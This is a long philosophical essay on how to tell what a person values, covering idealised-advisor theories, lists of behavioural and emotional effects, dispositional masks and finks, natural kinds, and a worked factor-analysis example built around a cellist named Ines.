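Lewis thought that calling the disposition to value the right things "rational" was only a change of words, and Smith disagreed. The dispute matters little for Ines, because her cello is like Leningrad in that no principle of reason requires a stranger to care about it. Improving her reasoning in Smith's way may therefore not help us tell whether she values it. Smith's view is more useful in Barak's case, because it treats depression that stops people from wanting what they judge desirable as a failure of rationality. An idealised Barak would therefore want to work things out with Abby, provided that he still judges this desirable.

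Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, introduced a way to avoid some of the problems with imagining an improved person. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete information about Lonnie's body and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what he would want for himself. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

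This matters because an improved version of a person has different needs from the actual person. An Ines who knew everything about the cello wouldn't want lessons, but she might want the actual Ines to take some. Smith later adopted the same device and illustrated it with a squash player who has just lost and is furious. A calm and rational version of him would shake his opponent's hand. But if the furious man went over, he might hit his opponent, so the calm version would advise him to leave.

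On Railton's account, idealised wants also have some influence on actual behaviour. If Lonnie drinks clear fluids and feels better, he may come to want them next time, even though nobody has explained dehydration to him. An observer could then see him moving towards what Lonnie-Plus would want. But Railton is asking what is good for Lonnie, and Lonnie doesn't care about clear fluids before he has drunk any.

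### When better conditions change the person

Improving someone's knowledge can change the values we are trying to measure. For example, a man halfway through a detective novel values the suspense. With full information, he would know who the murderer is, and there would be no suspense left to value. Railton's device handles this case, because the informed man can still want his actual self to read on in ignorance.

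Consulting an idealized adviser doesn't help when the process of idealization changes what the adviser cares about. Suppose that to inform Ines fully, we have her listen to every recording of the Bach suites, and she becomes so tired of the cello that she advises her actual self to sell hers. The advice would reflect her boredom, which the actual Ines doesn't share.

In a 1997 paper on dispositions, Lewis described a similar problem. A sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it, so the glass wouldn't break if struck, though it is fragile now. Lewis's solution was to ask what would happen if the glass were struck but kept whatever property now makes it fragile. Similarly, we would ask what Ines would advise if she learned more but kept whatever now makes her care about the cello.

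The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out a difficulty that applies to this solution. He imagines a robot whose goal is written in a particular place in its program. Its builders could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing the goal, but they wouldn't need to do this to find out the goal, because they could read it. People have no such place to look, so someone who idealises a person can't check that the person's values have stayed the same. If we could identify the state that makes Ines value the cello, we could hold it fixed, but we would then have little need to idealise her. The solution still has some use if we know roughly what the state is like, because rough knowledge is enough to suspect that 200 recordings of Bach might change it.

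### Taking in many lives

David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that no single person could have the knowledge these theories require. To compare possible lives, an adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. One of Sobel's examples is the life of a traditional Amish person who has never known any other way of living. Not knowing other ways of living is part of what that life is like, so an adviser who does know them can't experience it as that person does.

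Sobel considers two ways for the adviser to learn what different lives are like. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end, she will experience each one freshly. But there is no reason to trust the judgement of someone who has just recovered many lifetimes of memories. After knowing far richer lives, she might also regard her actual self's life much as we might regard life after a severe brain injury, and think her actual self would be better off dead.

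Rosati emphasises personality. A shy person and a confident person experience the same party differently, and nobody can be fully shy and fully confident at once. If the adviser is confident, she may underrate quiet lives. If she is a blend of every temperament, Ines may reasonably wonder why this stranger's opinion should count.

These arguments are convincing against an adviser who knows every possible life, but Ines doesn't need such an adviser to decide about the cello. She could compare a year of regular playing with a year without it, as people who have lived in both a city and a village can compare the two, if imperfectly. Lewis asked only for as much imagination as is humanly possible. But if the adviser compares only a few lives, it matters which ones she learns about and in what order.

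### Two ways for Ines to learn

Suppose Ines has two free evenings a week and wants to find out how to spend them. She decides to play in an amateur quartet for three months and visit hospice patients for another three. She could reasonably start with either.

If she starts with the quartet, her fingers recover by the sixth week, and she learns to hear the inner parts. When she moves on to the hospice, she takes her cello. One man asks for the same slow movement every week. She likes the patients, and the visits convince her that music is the best thing she can give anyone.

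If she starts with the hospice, she has no reason to bring an instrument she can hardly play. She sits and talks, mostly about people's families, and comes to judge an evening by whether she kept somebody company. When she then joins the quartet, she plays as well as she would have in the other order. But she finds it hard to care about a twenty-minute argument over one bar, and she leaves the quartet without regret.

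| | Quartet, then hospice | Hospice, then quartet |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Misses playing after a week without it | Misses the patients after a week away |
| Feedback | Praises her daughter for practising | Praises her daughter for phoning her grandmother |
| Stated importance | Puts music first | Puts keeping people company first |
| Described ideal | Plays every day | Has a house full of visitors |

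In both cases she has tried the same two things and made no factual mistake. She is calm, and her values are coherent. Yet all four effects now point to different values.

To see how this could happen, suppose that music and company both start at 3 points and that each three-month period adds 4. Two points go to whichever her current activity involves, and two go to whichever she already values more, because people notice what they care about. If she values them equally, the second two points are split evenly. If she starts with the quartet, music rises to 6 and company to 4, and the hospice then brings them to 8 and 6. If she starts with the hospice, music ends at 6 and company at 8.

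By contrast, the order of evidence shouldn't affect what someone concludes about a fixed fact. Suppose Ines begins with even odds that music matters more to her than company, and that the quartet triples these odds while the hospice halves them. She ends with odds of 1.5 to 1 in either order, because 3 × ½ is the same as ½ × 3. On Wentworth and Lorell's model, people gather evidence about values they already have, so the order shouldn't matter as long as Ines allows for the effect of one experience on the next. If she does that and the order still matters, at least one of the experiences has changed her values.

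Introducing the two versions of Ines to each other might not settle the matter, because each could understand how the other came to her view and still be glad to have taken her own route. A more modest conclusion is that Ines's idealised values include whatever both versions agree on. Both love her daughter, and neither thinks three hours a day on a phone is time well spent. Whether music or company comes first has no definite answer, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

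### Who chooses the ideal conditions

Those who define values by idealised valuing could reply that one of the two orders must be better. Carlsmith argues that there is no satisfactory way to choose, and considers three options:

- The choice could rest on something independent of Ines's attitudes, such as full information. But a mind that really had full information would be so unlike hers that she might not understand what it wanted. Carlsmith imagines a vastly enlarged version of himself who would rather have intricate patterns of light than a field of happy puppies, and who can't explain why.
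- It could rest on her present attitudes. But she may be undecided about whether to trust herself more when she is calm or when music has just moved her. This option also gives her opinions about procedures authority over everything else she cares about, and leaves no way to correct them.
- It could rest on the attitudes she would have after idealisation. But that is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Nor is it enough that she would approve of the procedure afterwards, since both versions of Ines approve of their own routes, and a successfully brainwashed person might too.

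Carlsmith allows that many reasonable procedures may lead to similar results, and that some vagueness is tolerable. Few of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake for him.

Carlsmith also worries that the theory makes people passive. If Ines's values are whatever an improved Ines would value, she can only try to guess what they are. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. On this view, which resembles Moran's account of avowals, people partly create their values by choosing. That may be right about Ines when she decides how to spend her evenings, but a friend buying her a birthday present can't make the choice for her and still needs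 evidence of what she values.

### Why idealise at all

In his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked what justifies the improved conditions. People who want to know the time have good reason to trust someone with an accurate watch, because the time doesn't depend on what anyone thinks and the watch helps to track it. But if Ines's attitudes are what make things valuable for her, there is no separate fact about value that better conditions could help her track. Her actual attitudes should then be enough, and the improvements look like a way to avoid embarrassing results.

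Sobel replied that information ensures that people's attitudes are about the right thing. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He wants gin, so correcting his belief doesn't override his attitudes. This is a good reason for correcting mistakes of fact, but it doesn't obviously justify making him calmer, more imaginative or more consistent.

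Svavarsdóttir discusses a related objection, that if an oracle told Ines what she would value in ideal conditions, she could answer "So what?" Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of theories like Lewis's should reply that the point of asking what has value is to go through the thinking and feeling oneself. An oracle would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when you are on the first page of a thriller. This reply explains why Ines might want to imagine the quartet for herself, but defenders who use it give up the idea that the idealised answer has authority just because it is idealised.

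Enoch's objection has much less force if idealised valuing is only an indicator of what Ines values now. Her present attitude to the cello is then independent of the idealisation, and some conditions reveal it better than others. A good night's sleep and a freshly tuned instrument would probably make her reactions more informative. Three months in a hospice might change her attitude, so what she valued afterwards would be weaker evidence of what she values today.

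## Whether a complete list of effects can be given

Emotion, feedback, stated importance and described ideals each miss some of what people value, but they don't all miss the same things, so together they might catch everything. A list of effects that catches everything a person values, and nothing else, is a covering set. It has to meet three requirements:

- Everything the person values shows in the listed effects.
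- Nothing else shows in them.
- Someone can apply the list without already knowing what the person values.

Without the last requirement, the task would be trivial. "Whatever Ines feels, says and does because she values something" is a complete list of effects, but nobody could use it to find out whether she values the cello.

The four effects cover more of a person's values than they first seem to. Someone may feel almost nothing about having a room to sleep in, but would be frightened and complain if the landlord threatened to evict them. The list therefore covers the value they place on the room, if it includes what people would feel and say in situations that may never arise.

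The list of effects is better at including what people value than at excluding what they value only as a means. A woman with diabetes may be terrified when she loses her insulin, criticise the pharmacy for running out, and call insulin the most important thing in her bag. If a doctor cured her, she would throw it away without regret. Insulin produces three of the four effects, and is missing only from her ideal life, in which she isn't ill. A list of what people value for its own sake needs some way to exclude it.

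People can also show both emotion and feedback without valuing the thing in question. The philosopher Kendall Walton thinks that sports fans get caught up in a match by make-believing that winning matters far more than they know it does, much as film audiences get caught up in the troubles of fictional characters. If he is right, fans could weep and shout at the referee without valuing the result. *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning* rejects this account, but we can't tell from the list of effects alone which side is right.

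Some attitudes are so close to valuing that hardly any list of effects could distinguish them from it. For example, the responses that would show that Schwitzgebel's neighbour Ethan valued his truck more than his education are nearly the same as those that would show that he wanted it more.

People must also be able to apply the list without knowing the answer, which raises a different problem. The four-effect list is short only because it consists of headings. "Emotion", for example, doesn't specify which emotion Ines should feel, or when. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares defining a belief to defining intelligence. Anyone can start a list of what a smart person is disposed to do, but "it seems impossible to finish it without circularity". The list eventually has to end with something like "and generally acts intelligently", just as a list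 for valuing the cello would end with "and otherwise responds like someone who values a cello".

People can recognize the effects of a value without a complete list of them. Few of us have considered what a nerdish love of squids would involve, but we can quickly suggest pictures of squids on the wall, pride in knowing their biology, and strong feelings about how they compare with octopuses. We can do this only because we already understand what it is to love something, so this ability can't define loving or valuing from scratch. We can still use it to find out whether a particular man loves squids, since it doesn't require us to know that already.

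### What else might belong on the list

The list leaves out conduct, which is an obvious effect of a person's values. A farmer who has got up at three in the morning every lambing season for fifty years may say that it's just a job, feel mostly tired, and have no ideal life to describe. If he values his flock, his conduct is almost the only sign of it.

Attention is another candidate. The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman argues that caring about someone consists partly of attending to them and their interests. A father who loves his son notices that the boy has stopped mentioning a friend, and he may notice this before he feels anything about it or has anything to say.

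In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz proposes adding a less obvious effect to the list, which is how a person divides up the options before choosing. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She now rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, and her feelings, speech and choices are secular. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "Should I have meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of a new day as starting at sunset. The question affects what she eats, because asking "Spicy or not?" might have led to a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her old life, although all four effects already on the list indicate that she doesn't.

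One could object that these divisions only reflect values that lie elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some machines. Suppose a designer builds three robots for the same hedge mazes. The one that trims the hedges needs to track their height, the one that finds the way out needs only a floor plan, and the one that clears the paths needs the position and weight of each obstacle. Someone who saw how each robot represented the maze could guess its job. But these representations add nothing to the robots' goals, because the designer chose them to suit goals already settled on.

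In people, the divisions have other sources. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often use a single verb for the whole movement. In one study, French speakers watching videos were also more likely to press a key to mark a new event when the direction changed. Past values can also affect the divisions, because reorganising old memories whenever someone's values change would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz argues that the divisions therefore contain information about values that a person's current rewards don't, and that the divisions are part of what the person values.

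The evidence doesn't support the last step very well. French speakers don't value changes of direction, so a division can be independent of someone's current rewards without being a value. Masha may be like a retired soldier who still thinks of three o'clock as fifteen hundred hours. Aronowitz calls her ambivalent, so she could become consistent either by dropping the question or by caring about the rule again. In a similar case, Zaid picks up his brother's bird-watching categories by habit. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, but is unsure whether this verdict is intuitive.

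The proposal is more convincing as a source of evidence about a person's values. Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks whichever of the options he considers is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating protects birds far better. Doing this once would be a mistake, but if he never sorted anything by its effect on birds, we might doubt that he cares about them as much as he thinks.

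On a free evening, Ines may think about the cello and decide against it, or she may only consider whether to read her phone or go to bed. In the second case, her choices show very little about how she ranks the cello against the phone, because she never compares them. But if she hasn't thought of the cello on a free evening for years, that is some evidence that she doesn't value it.

### Rules for combining the effects

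A longer list of effects doesn't help until we know how many of them a person has to show to count as valuing something. If each of the four effects is either present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. The table shows how many of these profiles count as valuing under four simple rules, and each rule's result for Ines before and after we add conduct to the list. It counts conduct as absent for the cello, which she plays twice a year, and present for her phone, which she reads for three hours a day.

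| Rule | Profiles that count, of 16 | Does she value the cello? (before / after adding conduct) | Does she value the phone? (before / after adding conduct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect is enough | 15 | Yes / yes | No / **yes** |
| At least two | 11 | Yes / yes | No / no |
| At least three | 5 | Yes / yes | No / no |
| All of them | 1 | Yes / **no** | No / no |

Adding conduct therefore changes nothing for Ines under the two middle rules. The long argument about whether it belongs on the list matters in her case only to people who hold one of the extreme rules. If any one effect is enough, she now counts as valuing her phone use and everything else she does regularly. If all the effects are required, she no longer counts as valuing the cello.

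The number of effects required matters more in mixed cases. The diabetic woman values insulin if three of the four effects are enough, but not if all four are necessary. Requiring all four would also mean that the nurse who loves looking after the sick doesn't value it, because the nurse describes an ideal world without illness. Barak, who is depressed and can do little more than say that his partnership matters, values it only if one effect is enough.

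These rules treat all the effects as equally important, but a rule doesn't have to. Someone might require emotion plus any one other effect. Four effects allow 166 different rules, even if we count only rules under which an extra effect never turns a yes into a no, and leave out the two that always give the same answer.

We can't choose among the 166 rules by testing them on clear cases, because they all give the same answers there. For example, Ines values her daughter, who produces all the effects, and doesn't value a lamp post in the next street, which produces none. The rules differ only about things that produce some of the effects but not all, and those are the cases we needed a rule for.

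Adding effects can't satisfy everybody either. If any one effect is enough to make something a value, each addition can only lengthen the list of a person's values, which may catch a missing value but may also let in something else. Each addition can only shorten that list if all the effects are required. Adding conduct, attention and the options a person considers brings the number of effects to seven, which can be present or absent in 128 combinations, and the "any" rule accepts 127 of them.

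### Masks and finks

All of this assumes that we can tell whether an effect is present. Many of the effects are dispositions, and the obvious way to define a disposition is with a conditional. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it, and Ines is disposed to grieve for her cello if losing it would make her grieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to this definition.

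A **mask** stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if someone struck it. If Ines takes a strong sedative before a recital, the music won't move her, though her attachment to the cello hasn't changed.

A **fink** creates or removes the disposition at the moment of the test. One example is a device that makes a dead electrical wire live whenever something is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the definition counts it as live already. Similarly, Ines may have stopped caring about her cello, but news that it had burned might revive her old attachment. She would then grieve for something that she doesn't value now. A fink can also switch off a live wire whenever something is about to touch it. Similarly, if a friend tests how much Ines values playing by paying her for each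 session, the money may make playing feel like work, so that she no longer values it.

A **mimic** produces the response when the disposition is absent. In a philosophers' example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile but would break if struck, because a man who hates styrofoam would hear the sound and tear the dish apart. If Walton is right about sports, make-believe is also a mimic, since it makes fans react as if they valued winning.

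These cases matter because almost any effect of valuing is most naturally stated as a conditional of this kind. Masks make a list miss things the person values, mimics make it include things they don't, and finks can do either. According to *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, most philosophers now think simple conditionals can't define dispositions, mainly because of finks and masks.

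Lewis dealt with the sorcerer's glass by holding its structure fixed, and this works for the wires too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't seem to help with masks. The packed glass keeps its structure when someone strikes it and still doesn't break.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition by distinguishing two dispositions. On their view, the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing. Jahn and Beck apply this to Barak, who isn't disposed to give weight to Abby's needs but may be disposed to do so when he isn't depressed. They put the plain disposition on their list and conclude that he lacks it. They also admit that surface theorists can disagree about which of the two belongs there, and whether Barak values his partnership may depend on the answer.

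They choose the plain disposition for the practical reason that it leaves less room for bogus excuses. But plain dispositions depend heavily on a person's surroundings. Suppose Ines's old teacher stops playing the cello in the evenings out of consideration for a light sleeper who has moved in downstairs. He is no longer disposed to play when he has a free evening, but it would be odd to say that he values the cello less.

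#### Normal conditions

The natural solution is to say that a person who values something responds in certain ways in normal conditions. A sedative and a sleeping neighbour are then exceptions, but it is hard to say what else is. Ines is tired on most evenings, so tiredness is normal for her in the ordinary sense. If "normal" instead means that nothing stops her values from showing, we have to know what she values before we can tell whether conditions are normal, which is the circularity the list was supposed to avoid.

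Schwitzgebel considers a possible solution, which is that when something merely prevents a response, it usually does so only in particular circumstances and leaves the rest of the pattern intact. A man who won't admit to having beer because he doesn't want to share it will still think about it and go to the fridge once his guest leaves. If he has forgotten the beer, many other responses will be missing too. By this standard, we can excuse Ines's dry eyes after the sedative if the next recital moves her, without knowing in advance whether she values the cello.

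Schwitzgebel doubts that this amounts to a rule. He thinks that excusing a failure because the general pattern still holds only restates what "all else being equal" meant. Someone still has to judge how wide the range of exceptional circumstances is and how much they matter. He also points out that scientific generalisations depend on the same kind of judgement. For example, rivers wear away the outer bank at a bend, unless the river is frozen or the bank is too hard, and nobody can list every exception.

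Setting aside exceptional circumstances, such as sedation, is a good way to defend the generalisation that people grieve when they lose what they value. It helps less with a definition, because in the hard cases the exceptional circumstances often never end. A sedative wears off by morning, but if Ines has been too tired to care about music for eleven years, there may be no rested state to compare her current one with.

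### What the responses are about

Even with a perfect list of responses, we would still have to work out what the person is responding to. Masha makes fish and noodles for her sister. We could say that she values cooking the meal, her sister's happiness, or her sister herself. Aronowitz notes that philosophers disagree about whether valuing is primarily directed at actions, outcomes, or objects such as people. A covering set is supposed to identify the things a person values, so it has to settle questions like this.

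Rafael's groans when Spain scores could likewise come from valuing football or from valuing the excitement around the tournament. Football and that excitement usually occur together in Munich in June, so we need occasions that separate them, such as watching an unimportant league match alone on a laptop and going to a crowded street carnival.

| | Carnival excites him | Carnival leaves him cold |
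|---|---|---|
| **Lonely match absorbs him** | He values both | He values football |
| **Lonely match bores him** | He values the excitement | He may value only the combination, or neither |

The bottom-right result is the hardest to interpret because it might mean that he values football in a crowded pub, football with these particular friends, or only the summer when he first lived in Munich. Each possibility requires another test, with no obvious place to stop. Masks can also spoil any of the tests. For example, he may just be tired on the night of the league match.

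Kubala doubts that dividing the object more finely will work in every case, and adds that Rafael's emotions are directed at the matches and their results rather than at the atmosphere. The direction of his emotions is a reasonable clue to what he values, but it isn't conclusive, since people at a party may laugh at the jokes although what they value is the company.

Sometimes an attachment may have no exact object. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel discusses a man crossing a stream who avoids a craggy rock. It may be indefinite whether he thinks that the rock is craggy, that the stone is craggy, or that it would be a poor foothold. If a belief about one rock can be indefinite, an attachment that has lasted thirty years probably can be too, and "the cello" may be only the best short description of what Ines cares about.

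### Accepting a vague list

One response to these difficulties is to stop asking for a complete list, as Schwitzgebel does for belief. He holds that every belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, some more central than others. Someone has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is sufficient, and none is necessary, just as a tiger can be white or have three legs and still be a tiger.

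Which respects matter depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel's example is Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school. She agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine. Though her state of mind is the same in both cases, we can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but we had better not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

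If this applies to valuing, it would explain why nobody can find the right rule for combining its effects. A friend choosing a birthday present for Ines should mainly consider what moves her and what she dreams of. The conductor of an amateur orchestra, who needs someone to turn up every Thursday, should give more weight to how often she plays. The friend can say she values the cello, the conductor can say she doesn't value it enough, and neither is mistaken.

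Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argues against this account of belief, but grants that in such cases it is natural to say that people believe something in some respects and not in others. The same seems true of valuing. When asked whether a friend is committed to the cello, people do say "she sort of is", and that is often the most accurate answer.

A vague list can't settle the arguments that made people want a definition. Timothy Schroeder also criticizes "messy" accounts of this kind for neglecting possible scientific explanations of why the dispositions go together. Schwitzgebel replied in 2012 that neither brain imaging nor any other research had yet produced a more useful set of categories. That is a reason to use the everyday stereotypes for now, but it doesn't show that nothing better is possible.

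### Discovering the list

The other response is that the effects belong together because they come from something real, and that investigation will show which ones belong on the list. Wentworth defended this idea, playing devil's advocate, after Eli Tyre proposed that people stop using the word "values" and say which of its many meanings they have in mind. Wentworth argued that outside mathematics, people's definitions almost never match the way they use their words. Political scientists can recognise power when they see it, but their definitions of it cover far too much. A devout Christian may say that his values are whatever the Bible commands, but when a hard question comes up, he decides first and finds a supporting passage afterwards, so his values must have some other source. If people are all referring to the same thing and describing it badly, replacing the word with their descriptions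 would make matters worse.

Steven Byrnes was not convinced. He asked about someone who claims to follow Biblical values, says that immigration is wrong, and cheats on his spouse. Wentworth seemed to discount the man's general claim and treat his specific opinions as the sign of his real values, but that amounts to choosing one of the meanings on Tyre's list. Byrnes also thought that a word can cover several clusters connected only by analogy. For example, people, journeys, triangles and stories can all have "legs", but nobody expects to discover what all legs have in common.

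Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, provides a theory that could support Wentworth. John Locke thought that nature makes things similar or different, but that people decide how to sort them into kinds. Boyd points out that if the sorting were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect the next member of a kind to resemble the last. For example, the cello, the curtains and some carrots in Ines's house all begin with "c", but knowing that she would grieve for the cello doesn't help us predict how she would feel about losing the carrots. Kinds that support predictions must therefore follow how causes connect properties in the world.

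Boyd extends this to kinds that have no strict definition, only a cluster of properties that tend to occur together. We have to discover which properties belong to the cluster rather than choose them. Boyd also argues that a word can refer to such a kind even if none of its users could define it correctly, as long as the things it refers to influence how people use it. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. If valuing is such a kind, the four effects are a first attempt to describe it, and we would add attention or conduct to the list if either turned out to occur with the others for the same underlying reason.

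In *On Boyd* (1991), the philosopher Ian Hacking welcomes the theory of clusters but resists extending natural kinds to human ones. He objects that people respond to being classified. For example, if Ines's friends have always called her a musician, she may buy recital tickets and praise practice partly to live up to the description. Schwitzgebel notices a similar pressure. If a woman loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others for no apparent reason, we feel uneasy and press her to say whether she "really" likes it.

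Effects that go together because of social pressure still form a cluster, and her friends can still use some of them to predict the others. But the cluster might be different in a society that expected different things of musicians, so a list discovered in one place might not work in another.

Boyd's theory also doesn't guarantee the strict covering set we started with. Any one property in a cluster can be missing, so some mixed cases will still have no clear answer. The theory doesn't guarantee a single cluster either. Investigation might show that what moves people and what they dream of go together for one reason, while what they praise and what they call important go together for another. We would then have to split "Does Ines value the cello?" into two questions, as happened with "Is this jade?" when a nineteenth-century chemist found that the name covered two different minerals.

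## Inferring a hidden value from several effects at once

If what moves people, what they praise, what they call important and what they dream of all come from one source, these effects should vary together in a particular way. Psychologists look for this kind of pattern with factor analysis. Its best-known version, the common factor model, goes back to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. As *Factor Analysis* (2004) explains, the model assumes that measurements vary together because common factors influence them, though to different degrees.

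Suppose researchers score a few thousand people on how strongly music moves them, how warmly they praise others for playing, and how important they say music is. In a model with one hidden value, each score has two parts:

emotion = λ × valuing + other causes

The loading λ is the correlation between the effect and the hidden value. The other causes, such as tiredness or good manners, are unrelated to the value and to one another. So people who are more easily moved by music also tend to praise it more, but only because they value it more, and the correlation between two effects is the product of their loadings.

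Here are some invented correlations: 0.48 between emotion and feedback, 0.40 between emotion and stated importance, and 0.30 between feedback and stated importance. Multiplying the two that involve emotion and dividing by the third leaves the square of emotion's loading:

0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

The loading is therefore 0.8 for emotion, 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 for feedback, and 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 for stated importance. Emotion is the best indicator of the hidden value, although nobody has measured that value directly.

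Two effects would be too few to determine the loadings. A correlation of 0.48 between them could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, 0.96 and 0.5, or about 0.69 each. Three effects give three correlations for three loadings, so the researchers can solve for the loadings but have no further correlation to check them against.

### Testing for a single cause

A fourth effect lets us test the model. Suppose the role of music in people's described ideals correlates at 0.32 with emotion. Its loading must then be 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, and the model predicts that the last two correlations in the table will be 0.24 and 0.20.

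| | Feedback | Stated importance | Described ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Feedback | | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Stated importance | | | 0.20 |

There is a quick way to check all six. The four effects can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations should give the same answer each time:

0.48 × 0.20 = 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096

Real data could easily fail this test. People who have thought of themselves as musicians since childhood may call music important and put it in their ideal lives only because of that self-image. If both effects have a loading of 0.5 on self-image, their correlation rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, from 0.20 to 0.45. The first product is then 0.216, while the other two are still 0.096.

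The failure shows that one hidden cause isn't enough, but not which effects share an extra cause. Perhaps some people are more expressive, so they cry more easily and give more praise. Both explanations fit all six correlations exactly, but they give the hidden value very different loadings.

| Extra cause | Emotion | Feedback | Stated importance | Described ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image, affecting statements and ideals | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
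| Expressiveness, affecting emotion and feedback | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If self-image is the extra cause, Ines's friends should trust her tears more than her words, and if expressiveness is, they should do the opposite. A fifth effect could show which it is, provided that neither self-image nor expressiveness influences it. Her conduct might be such an effect, since it would correlate more strongly with emotion if the extra cause is self-image, and with stated importance if it is expressiveness.

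### From many people to one

These loadings describe differences between people. A loading of 0.8 means that people who value music more than others also tend to be more moved by it. It doesn't mean that Ines will be more moved in the months when she values music more. Similarly, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when going faster.

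In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that, in measurement models generally, the hidden variable can cause the measurements. But they argue that in a model of differences between people, this causal relation doesn't apply to the individual person. Drawing causal conclusions about one person requires modeling the processes within that person.

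For Ines, this would mean measuring all four effects many times over a period in which her attachment to the cello changed. If that attachment stayed the same all year, weekly changes in her tears, praise and remarks must have come from something else, such as her mood. A single factor might then fit the measurements well but represent her mood rather than the value. Researchers would also have to allow for one week's answers influencing the next, because she would remember them.

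It might be more practical to vary the object instead of the date. Researchers could measure Ines's four responses to fifty things, from her daughter to a lamp post in the next street, and see whether the responses rise and fall together across them. The results would at least be about Ines, and she would value some of the things much more than others, which the test requires.

### Why a perfect fit leaves scores open

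Suppose the four effects pass the test and their loadings are exactly 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers still can't work out precisely how much any particular person values music. For each effect, they calculate λ² / (1 − λ²), where λ is the loading, and get 1.78, 0.56, 0.33 and 0.19. The total is 2.86, so the four effects together explain 2.86 / 3.86, or about 74%, of the differences in the hidden value. Emotion alone explains 64%, so the other three add only about 10 percentage points.

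A person's score on the hidden value is therefore the part that the four effects predict plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with any of them. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 how much this allows the scores to vary. If researchers reverse the sign of everyone's remainder, the new scores fit the model exactly as well as the old ones. For example, the four effects might predict that Ines is 0.6 standard deviations above average. With a remainder of 0.5 she scores 1.1, well above average, and with the sign reversed she scores 0.1, close to average. The two sets of scores have the same predicted part, which is 74% of the variance, but opposite remainders, so their correlation is only 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

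The problem is worse with fewer or weaker effects. Ward calculates in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that with two equally good measures that correlate at 1/3, two equally acceptable sets of scores can have no correlation. Adding measures helps, and Ward recommends at least six to eight for each scale. Waller (2023) complains in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that few textbooks mention the problem, so many researchers don't know about it.

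How serious this is depends on what the hidden value is. If valuing is a real state, as the layer account holds, at most one set of scores is right, but we can't tell which from the four effects. (Ward notes that Roderick McDonald defended a similar view, on which the scores are unique but unknown.) If "valuing" only means whatever makes the model fit, there is no fact about whether Ines is at 1.1 or 0.1.

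### Whether anything lies behind the effects

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. It contrasts this with theories that emphasise correlation. Having a musical grandmother may predict how much people value the cello, but it can't be a valid measure of that, because how much someone values the cello has no effect on whether their grandmother was musical.

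This is close to Lewis's idea that valuing is whatever fills a certain causal role, and it sets a demanding standard for the four effects. They could pass the test with the three products even if their common cause isn't valuing. Suppose there is no separate state of valuing, and people's feelings about music directly cause their praise, their statements and their ideals, with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. If a questionnaire measure of those feelings correlates with them at 0.8, the researchers will find exactly the correlations in the first table, but the hidden factor will be the feelings. Someone who thinks valuing is a sentiment could accept this result, but someone who thinks it also requires a belief or a policy could not.

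On the network view, the effects may have no common cause. *Teachers’ Readiness to Implement Robotics in Education*, which applies the method to an unrelated questionnaire, explains that network researchers think responses occur together because they influence one another. Being moved by a recital may lead Ines to praise the cellist, and hearing herself praise cellists may lead her to call the cello important. She may then put it in her ideal life because she has just said it matters. This resembles the surface account, since her valuing the cello would be nothing more than this pattern of responses.

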